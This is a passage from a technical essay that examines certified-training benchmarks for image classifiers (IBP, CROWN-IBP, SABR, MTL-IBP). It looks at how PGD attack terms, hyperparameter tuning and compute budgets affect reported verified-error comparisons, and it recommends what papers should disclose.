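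*CTBENCH* appeared a year before this criticism, so it doesn't answer it. The paper does say that it aimed to maximise certified accuracy, as in earlier work, and that any gain in standard accuracy was a bonus. Its appendix shows how the two accuracies change together for SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP at 2/255, but this doesn't help a reader who would prefer a different balance and has only the main table.

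The grid search also seems to have missed better settings for SABR, which affects the ranking even on verified error. On TinyImageNet, the retuned SABR network has a verified error of 79.04%, although De Palma and colleagues had already reached 74.15% with SABR. The search selected a small box 0.4 times the width of the full one. Kaulen and colleagues later reached 71.14% with a box only 0.002 times the full width, along with other changes. SABR's settings therefore probably account for most of MTL-IBP's 6.77-point lead over SABR in the retuned results.

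The grid also restricted IBP, because it gave the ordinary loss at most 0.3 of the weight and IBP often does better with more. For example, an IBP network that Kaulen and colleagues trained at 2/255 started with κ = 0.767. Its standard error was 28.60%, 3.91 points below the retuned network's, and its verified error was only 0.45 points higher.

### A search for the whole trade-off

Kaulen and colleagues propose comparing Pareto fronts instead of single networks. A configuration is on the Pareto front if no other known configuration does better on one of the two accuracies without doing worse on the other. They searched for the fronts of IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP with multi-objective Bayesian optimisation, an automatic method for choosing which settings to try next. It works as follows:

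1. Train and test networks with ten random configurations.
2. Fit two statistical models, called Gaussian processes, that predict standard and certified accuracy from the settings and estimate how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Choose the configuration with the largest expected improvement to the front, then train and test it.
4. Update the models and repeat until 100 configurations have been tried.

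The method measures improvement by the increase in the area that the front dominates. Suppose the front contains two networks, one with 70% standard and 50% certified accuracy and the other with 80% and 40%. Together they dominate an area of 70 × 50 + 10 × 40 = 3,900. A new network with 76% and 47% would raise this to 70 × 50 + 6 × 47 + 4 × 40 = 3,942, an improvement of 42. The method weights such gains by their probability, so it will sometimes try an uncertain configuration that could improve the front a lot.

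They ran each search three times with different random seeds and merged the three fronts, for a total of 300 trials per method and benchmark. Repeating the search guards against getting stuck in one region, but it doesn't average out random variation between training runs, because each trial trains only one network.

The search covers settings that most papers had fixed by hand, including the optimiser, the learning rate, the L1 penalty, the training radius and the length of each training phase. For SABR and MTL-IBP it also varies the attack, using 1 to 10 PGD steps, a range of step sizes, and a radius up to three times the usual one. Each attack has a single random start.

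Running branch and bound on every trial would take too much computation, so the search instead tries to certify each image with IBP, then with CROWN-IBP, and finally with CROWN. Only networks on the resulting front go to αβ-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier, which runs for up to 1,000 seconds per image. If the front has more than five networks, the program groups near-duplicates and verifies one from each group.

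The stand-in works well at 8/255, where it ranked the IBP and CROWN-IBP networks exactly as branch and bound did. At 2/255 it is less reliable for MTL-IBP, with a rank correlation of only 0.33 over ten networks. The search also required a certified accuracy of at least 40% at this radius. CROWN-IBP bounds give the retuned MTL-IBP network from *CTBENCH* a certified accuracy of only 23.31%. CROWN would probably certify more, but the search may still have excluded networks that only branch and bound can verify.

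### How much of the lead remains

The next table lists, for each method, the network with the lowest verified error on its front:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: standard error | Verified error | CIFAR-10, 8/255: standard error | Verified error | TinyImageNet: standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 30.82% | 44.01% | 49.02% | 64.65% | 68.08% | 78.18% |
| CROWN-IBP | 23.67% | 39.06% | 50.27% | 65.22% | 69.18% | 77.80% |
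| SABR | 20.10% | 35.51% | 45.07% | 65.04% | 59.39% | 71.14% |
| MTL-IBP | 20.90% | 35.39% | 48.13% | 64.26% | 60.25% | 69.33% |

The biggest surprise is CROWN-IBP at 2/255. It uses no attacks, but its verified error of 39.06% is lower than COLT's published 39.5% and close to TAPS's. Compared with the retuned network in *CTBENCH*, its verified error is 3.83 points lower and its standard error is 8.73 points lower. Part of this improvement may come from the bounds, because Kaulen and colleagues left out loss fusion, a shortcut that makes CROWN-IBP faster but gave worse results on CIFAR-10.

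If we compare the best PGD-using method with the better of IBP and CROWN-IBP, the lead in verified error changes as follows:

| Benchmark | First published | Grid search | Bayesian search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 9.27 points | 7.30 points | 3.67 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 points | 0.13 points | 0.39 points |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.16 points | 5.59 points | 8.47 points |

More than half of the published lead at 2/255 disappears with equal tuning. The rest might shrink with a longer search, because the area under CROWN-IBP's front still grew by 2.88% over the last 25 trials of each run, while MTL-IBP's did not grow. On TinyImageNet, however, the lead is as large as before, so weak baselines do not fully explain the small-radius gains.

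The lead in verified error at 8/255 was always small. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled, and all four methods contribute networks to the combined front at 8/255. IBP and CROWN-IBP produce the networks with the lowest standard errors. One IBP network has a standard error of 37.80% and a verified error of 71.67%. Among the SABR networks, the one with the lowest standard error has 40.88% and 71.32%, so its standard error is about three points higher than the IBP network's and its verified error a third of a point lower. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP has the lowest verified error in their comparison with earlier work, at 6.00%, compared with 6.27% for MTL-IBP and 6.45% for SABR.

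The results at 8/255 call for some caution. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the published MTL-IBP configuration in their own code, CROWN certified 32.33% of the images, compared with the published 34.64%. This 2.31-point gap is several times the lead in question, though they call the differences between code bases negligible. Their searches also used batches of 512 images where earlier work used 128, although larger batches had hurt certified training in their preliminary tests. MTL-IBP and the other methods might therefore do somewhat better at this radius than their front suggests.

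At the smaller radii, SABR and MTL-IBP each do best in a different part of the trade-off between standard and verified error. This is clear on TinyImageNet, where SABR has the lowest standard error and MTL-IBP has the lowest verified error. One SABR network has a standard error of 57.90% and a verified error of 72.58%, compared with 60.25% and 69.33% for the best MTL-IBP network.

At 2/255 the case for MTL-IBP is weaker. Its lowest verified error is only 0.12 points below SABR's, and Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.5 points as insignificant. Among the networks with lower standard error, a SABR network with 18.04% standard and 35.89% verified error beats an MTL-IBP network with 18.46% and 37.18% on both measures. SABR is therefore probably the better choice here for standard error, and either method is reasonable for verified error.

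### The current best figures

All these results are probably too optimistic, because both studies tuned on the images they used for testing. Kaulen and colleagues did this to stay comparable with earlier work, then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. The new fronts were worse throughout at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that published results substantially overstate how well the methods generalise. But if the new networks trained on only the remaining four fifths of the images, some of the decline comes from having less data.

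Choosing the best of 300 single runs also favours lucky ones. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected 2/255 configurations with three seeds each, some were worse than others on both accuracies and so no longer belonged on a Pareto front.

With these reservations, the lowest verified errors for ordinary ReLU networks in August 2026 were about 35% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 64% at 8/255 and 69% on TinyImageNet. The distillation method AD-CERT holds the first two, but its lead over the MTL-IBP networks from the Bayesian search is only 0.47 and 0.10 points. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP's 69.33% is 2.48 points better than AD-CERT's 71.81%. A better search for an older loss thus gained more on this benchmark than the newer method had, and nobody has yet given AD-CERT the same kind of search. (SortNet's specialised architecture is still well ahead at 8/255.)

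All of these ReLU results come from methods that train on attacks. The best MTL-IBP network on TinyImageNet was trained with seven PGD steps at about 2.3 times the normal radius, whereas De Palma and colleagues used one step at the normal radius. The hyperparameter search also changed many other settings, so the longer attack may not be what helped.

### Does either study isolate the attack?

Both studies compare whole methods, each with its own best settings, and neither was designed to measure the effect of PGD. But some of their comparisons come close to a controlled test of that effect.

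In *CTBENCH*, the best settings for IBP and MTL-IBP happen to match at 8/255 and on MNIST at ε = 0.3, except that MTL-IBP replaces half of the certified loss with loss from a single-step attack. Averaged over three seeds, the standard error at 8/255 fell from 51.26% to 46.28% with the attack, while the verified error went from 65.01% to 64.77%. On MNIST, the standard error fell from 1.45% to 1.25% and the verified error stayed at 6.18%. The team also averaged the weights of the MTL-IBP networks, but not the IBP networks, over several points in training. These runs therefore don't fully isolate the attack, and they measure the effect of substituting it for part of the certified loss rather than adding it to the full loss.

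Kaulen and colleagues also trained MTL-IBP with 20 values of α from 0.000001 to 1, with everything else fixed. Like the earlier experiments with α, this one can't separate the effects of the attack and the bound.

The searches for IBP and MTL-IBP give a better comparison. If κ stays constant, the IBP loss is the MTL-IBP loss with the original image in place of the attacked one. Each search used 300 trials to find the best settings, including the balance between the two loss terms. MTL-IBP's verified error was lower than IBP's by 8.62 points at 2/255, 0.39 points at 8/255 and 8.85 points on TinyImageNet.

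In an earlier ablation at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues found a much larger effect of 27 points. But they adjusted only α, and a loss without attacks evidently needs very different settings. Their result therefore measures how much a recipe designed around attacks depends on them. The 8.62 points are closer to what attacks add when both versions are tuned.

Even this comparison does not treat the two methods identically. Kaulen and colleagues took the batch normalisation averages from unperturbed images for IBP but from attacked images for MTL-IBP, and the balance between the two loss terms could change during training only for IBP.

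## When is it fair to compare a result that used PGD with one that did not?

A comparison meant to show which bound trains better networks is fair only if the attack term is the same on both sides, because otherwise that term could account for the difference. If the aim is to find the complete recipe that gives the best certified network, one recipe may use PGD and the other not, since the certificates are valid either way. Each recipe should then get comparable tuning and computing time.

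These questions are easy to confuse because a name such as "IBP" can mean a way of computing bounds or a complete recipe with its own loss, schedule and architecture. For methods built around an attack, such as SABR and TAPS, only the question about recipes makes sense.

### Two readings of the early IBP baseline

Zhang and colleagues asked readers to compare CROWN-IBP's 66.94% with 73.52%, the IBP result without PGD, rather than with the published 68.44%, which used PGD. There is a good case for this, because their contribution was a new bound and a PGD loss could be added to CROWN-IBP as well as to IBP. Comparing CROWN-IBP with 68.44% would credit IBP's bound with the effect of the PGD loss. The attack settings were also unpublished, so other researchers could not have added exactly the same PGD loss to CROWN-IBP.

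There is an equally good case for comparing with 68.44%, the result for the IBP network trained with PGD. Zhang and colleagues also claimed to outperform all earlier certified defences based on linear relaxation or bound propagation. That claim is about finished networks, including this one, which anyone who needed a certified network in 2019 could have used however it was trained. CROWN-IBP also takes more computation than IBP, so it would be odd to allow the extra computation for a bound but rule out an attack.

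CROWN-IBP has the lower verified error on either reading. But even 73.52% is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of the bound, because the two networks differ in other ways. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues give 73.52% as the IBP result when κ falls from 1 to 0.5. They lowered it to 72.68% by using smaller batches and reducing the learning rate later. The 66.94% network used κ = 0 throughout. The 6.58-point gap therefore breaks down as follows:

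| Change | Verified error afterwards | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: IBP without PGD, κ from 1 to 0.5 | 73.52% | – |
| New batch size and learning rate schedule | 72.68% | −0.84 points |
| CROWN-IBP bound instead of IBP | 69.55% | −3.13 points |
| κ = 0 throughout | 66.94% | −2.61 points |

The number of points credited to each change depends on the order of the steps. If κ changes before the bound, κ accounts for 1.46 points and the bound for 4.28. The bound therefore contributed roughly 3 to 4.5 points, and the other changes contributed the rest.

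### The missing cell

Two bounds, each with and without PGD, make four possible networks. The early papers give verified errors for three of them:

| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Without PGD | With PGD |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 73.52% | 68.44% |
| CROWN-IBP | 66.94% | not reported |

Even if we ignore the differences in κ and schedule, these figures don't tell us what PGD would do for CROWN-IBP, or how far ahead CROWN-IBP would be if both used PGD. To see why, write the four errors as

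- IBP without PGD: m
- IBP with PGD: m + a
- CROWN-IBP without PGD: m + b
- CROWN-IBP with PGD: m + a + b + c

Here a is the effect of the attack on IBP, b is the effect of the bound without an attack, and c is the interaction, meaning how much the effect of one changes when the other is present. Three results can't determine four unknowns. They give m = 73.52, a = −5.08 and b = −6.58, but leave c completely open. Different values in the missing cell would lead to very different conclusions:

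| Missing verified error | Effect of PGD on CROWN-IBP | CROWN-IBP's lead when both use PGD | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61.86% | −5.08 points | 6.58 points | The two effects simply add up (c = 0) |
| 64.00% | −2.94 points | 4.44 points | The effects partly overlap |
| 66.94% | None | 1.50 points | PGD helps IBP but not CROWN-IBP |
| 68.44% | +1.50 points | None | The tighter bound has no advantage once both use PGD |

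An error below 61.86% would mean that the bound and the attack reinforce each other, and an error above 68.44% would mean that IBP is the better bound to combine with PGD.

The first row is unlikely because it would require a 2019 recipe to reach a verified error of 61.86% just by adding an attack. In August 2026, the best ordinary ReLU networks had a verified error of about 64% at this radius, even after years of better recipes and with much stronger verifiers. The two effects therefore probably overlap, so it would be a mistake to subtract 5.08 points from CROWN-IBP's error to correct for PGD.

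The choice of κ gives another reason to expect this. PGD may have helped the early IBP network mainly by replacing some of the ordinary loss. The 66.94% network was trained with κ = 0, so it had no ordinary loss to replace. Adding PGD would instead take weight from the certified loss, which could loosen the bounds.

A better experiment would use the same schedule and the same κ, falling from 1 to 0.5, in all four cells. The results without PGD already exist (72.68% for IBP and 69.55% for CROWN-IBP), so only the two PGD networks would need training. Both should use the same number of attack steps and the same attack radius. The weight of the attack is harder to choose fairly, because a tighter bound may work best with a different weight, so it would be best to try several weights for each bound and compare the resulting trade-offs between standard and verified error.

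De Palma and colleagues define their mixed losses for bounds from any incomplete verifier, so the loss for the missing cell can use CROWN-IBP's bounds in place of IBP's without new theory.

Even a complete two-by-two table would answer the question for only one training recipe. In *CTBENCH*, where neither IBP nor CROWN-IBP trains on attacks, IBP leads by 2.69 points at 8/255, which reverses the 2019 ranking. The newer networks use batch normalisation and better initial weights, and this version of CROWN-IBP uses the loss fusion shortcut. Any of these could have changed how much CROWN-IBP's tighter bound helps.

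### What the attack costs

Gowal and colleagues did not time a mixed loss, but their MNIST timings (1.5 seconds per epoch for ordinary training, 3.5 for IBP and 8.5 for adversarial training) allow a rough estimate. The seven PGD steps account for about 7 seconds, or 1 second each. The estimates below add the cost of an attack to IBP's time:

| Training | Seconds per epoch | Compared with IBP |
|---|---|---|
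| IBP (measured) | 3.5 | 1.0 times |
| IBP, single-step attack replaces the ordinary loss (estimate) | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| IBP, seven-step attack replaces the ordinary loss (estimate) | 10.5 | 3.0 times |
| IBP, seven-step attack added as a third loss (estimate) | 12.0 | 3.4 times |

The last row is higher because the network has to process both the original and the attacked image.

These estimates may be too high for larger networks. In De Palma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, training with a single-step attack took 10,800 seconds, and each extra step added about 990 seconds. At that rate, a single step adds about 10% to the training time, which fits their description of its overhead as minimal, and seven steps add about 70%.

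CROWN-IBP's tighter bound lengthens training by a similar factor. On the large CIFAR-10 network, Zhang and colleagues measured 40,496 seconds for IBP and 91,288 seconds for CROWN-IBP on the same four GPUs, or 2.25 times as long. This is between the two estimates for a seven-step attack, 1.7 and 3.0.

### What equal compute would mean

The simplest way to match computing time is to train the faster method for longer. If a seven-step attack makes each epoch 1.7 to 3 times as long, plain IBP could train for roughly 5,400 to 9,600 epochs in the time that IBP with PGD needs for 3,200. That may not be the best use of the time, since a later IBP recipe with batch normalisation reached a lower error in 160 epochs. A fairer rule is to give both methods the same number of GPU hours, which can be used for longer training, a larger network or more tuning.

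A comparison of recipes should put similar effort into finding a good training schedule for each, because identical settings can favor one method. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues trained most CROWN-IBP networks for 200 epochs in batches of 256, but trained IBP for 100 epochs in batches of 100. The longer schedule made IBP worse by one to two points. At ε = 0.4, it lowered CROWN-IBP's verified error from 12.84% to 12.06%, compared with 14.80% for the best IBP network. Using separate schedules was therefore reasonable, but the IBP schedule came from the earlier paper, while the CROWN-IBP schedule was new.

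Tuning budgets raise the same problem. Kaulen and colleagues gave every method 300 trials per benchmark, but trials with attacks take longer. Based on the estimate from the CIFAR-10 timings, ten PGD steps roughly double the training time, so an IBP search could run up to twice as many trials in the same GPU hours. However, SABR and MTL-IBP have more settings to tune, such as the number of attack steps and the attack radius, so each trial covers less of their search space. Neither equal trials nor equal hours is completely neutral, but a paper can report both.

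Verification can also take a lot of computing time. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying MTL-IBP networks and 1,585 hours verifying SABR networks. A recipe with little weight on the certified loss may save no time overall if its networks need long branch-and-bound runs. Kaulen and colleagues argue that the field should aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images. For someone who has to certify many inputs, a slightly higher verified error from a quick verifier may be the better result.

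### What a paper should disclose

To tell which question a results table answers, readers need to know how each row was produced. The table below lists the details they need and checks them against the row for the 8/255 IBP network in the main results table of Gowal and colleagues.

| What to disclose | What the IBP paper discloses for this row |
|---|---|
| Every loss term and its final weight | An ordinary and a certified loss, but no PGD loss. The final κ was either 0 or 0.5, without saying which. |
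| Training attack: steps, step size, radius and restarts | Nothing for the IBP network. The adversarially trained baseline used seven steps with the Adam optimiser. |
| Training radius | 8/255 in the table, but 10% more in the appendix |
| Verifier and time limit | A mixed-integer solver with ten minutes per image, then linear programming. A separate table gives the result with IBP alone. |
| Tuning objective and budget | The better of the two κ values, with no definition of "better" and no total number of runs |
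| Random seeds | Ten runs for some MNIST experiments, but no number for this network |
| Source of each baseline | Own runs and published results in separate groups, with notes on differences in architecture, attack, verifier and radius |

The paper handles verifiers and baselines well. Its most serious omission is the PGD loss, which it could have reported in one line of the appendix. The training radius is a reason to check the appendix even when the table seems clear.

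Kaulen and colleagues found that most publications on certified training don't disclose their tuning objective or procedure. This matters for PGD because the weight given to the attack affects both standard and verified error. If one team tunes for verified error alone and another for the sum of standard and verified accuracy, their networks may differ even if they use the same loss.

*CTBENCH* criticises the common practice of copying baseline figures from papers that used other verifiers and time limits. Authors copy figures to save computing time, which is acceptable for a rough overview if the table marks the copied rows. The table should also include any notes the original source gave for those rows, or readers may never learn that an attack was involved.

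Even a complete list won't show everything. *CTBENCH* corrected faults in batch normalisation that readers could have found only by studying the code closely, not by reading the papers. Authors should therefore also release the code and exact configuration for each row.

### Cheaper ways to isolate the attack

A full ablation would test every combination of bound, attack, κ and training radius, with tuning and several seeds for each, and this would take more computation than many groups have. Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that fair evaluation already needs so much computation that it could limit the field to groups with access to large computing systems.

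Isolating one attack term takes far less computation, and little compared with the value of settling how to read a paper's main result. The timings above suggest that a seven-step attack adds about twice the training time of plain IBP. At that rate, training the missing CROWN-IBP network with PGD would take about 172,000 seconds, or two days, on the four GPUs that Zhang and colleagues used.

A smaller network takes less time to train. Their medium-sized CIFAR-10 network trained in 1,407 seconds with IBP and 4,137 seconds with CROWN-IBP, on a single GPU over 200 epochs. By the same estimate, training all four cells would take less than five hours, and five repetitions would take about a day.

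Small networks can mislead, however. The next table gives CROWN-IBP's lead in verified error over IBP at 8/255 for the three network sizes that Zhang and colleagues trained on the long schedule:

| κ during training | Small network | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 throughout | 2.36 points | 2.98 points | 4.28 points |
| from 1 to 0.5 | −0.47 points | 2.03 points | 3.13 points |
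| from 1 to 0 | −0.22 points | 3.66 points | 3.05 points |

On the small network, CROWN-IBP was slightly worse than IBP for two of the three κ schedules. Someone who tested only that network could have concluded that the tighter bound didn't help. On the medium network, CROWN-IBP was better every time, as it was at full size, though the size of its lead was not exactly the same. An ablation of the attack term should therefore use at least a medium-sized network, and ideally confirm the result with one run at full size.

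Authors can also save time on verification. At 8/255, the IBP bound is usually close enough to the branch-and-bound result for a first comparison. Branch and bound is still needed at 2/255, but a shorter time limit helps. With 100 seconds per image instead of 1,000, Kaulen and colleagues needed only 208 hours for the MTL-IBP networks and 227 for the SABR networks, and the Pareto fronts stayed the same. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds. Cutting the number of tuning trials did more harm than shortening the time limit, although 50 trials per seed often gave a good approximation.

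Some comparisons need no new baseline training. *CTBENCH* released its trained networks along with its code, so researchers can run their own verifier on those networks instead of copying figures obtained with a different verifier. Researchers who can't do even one extra training run can still list every loss term and describe their result as a comparison of training recipes, without crediting the whole difference to a new bound.
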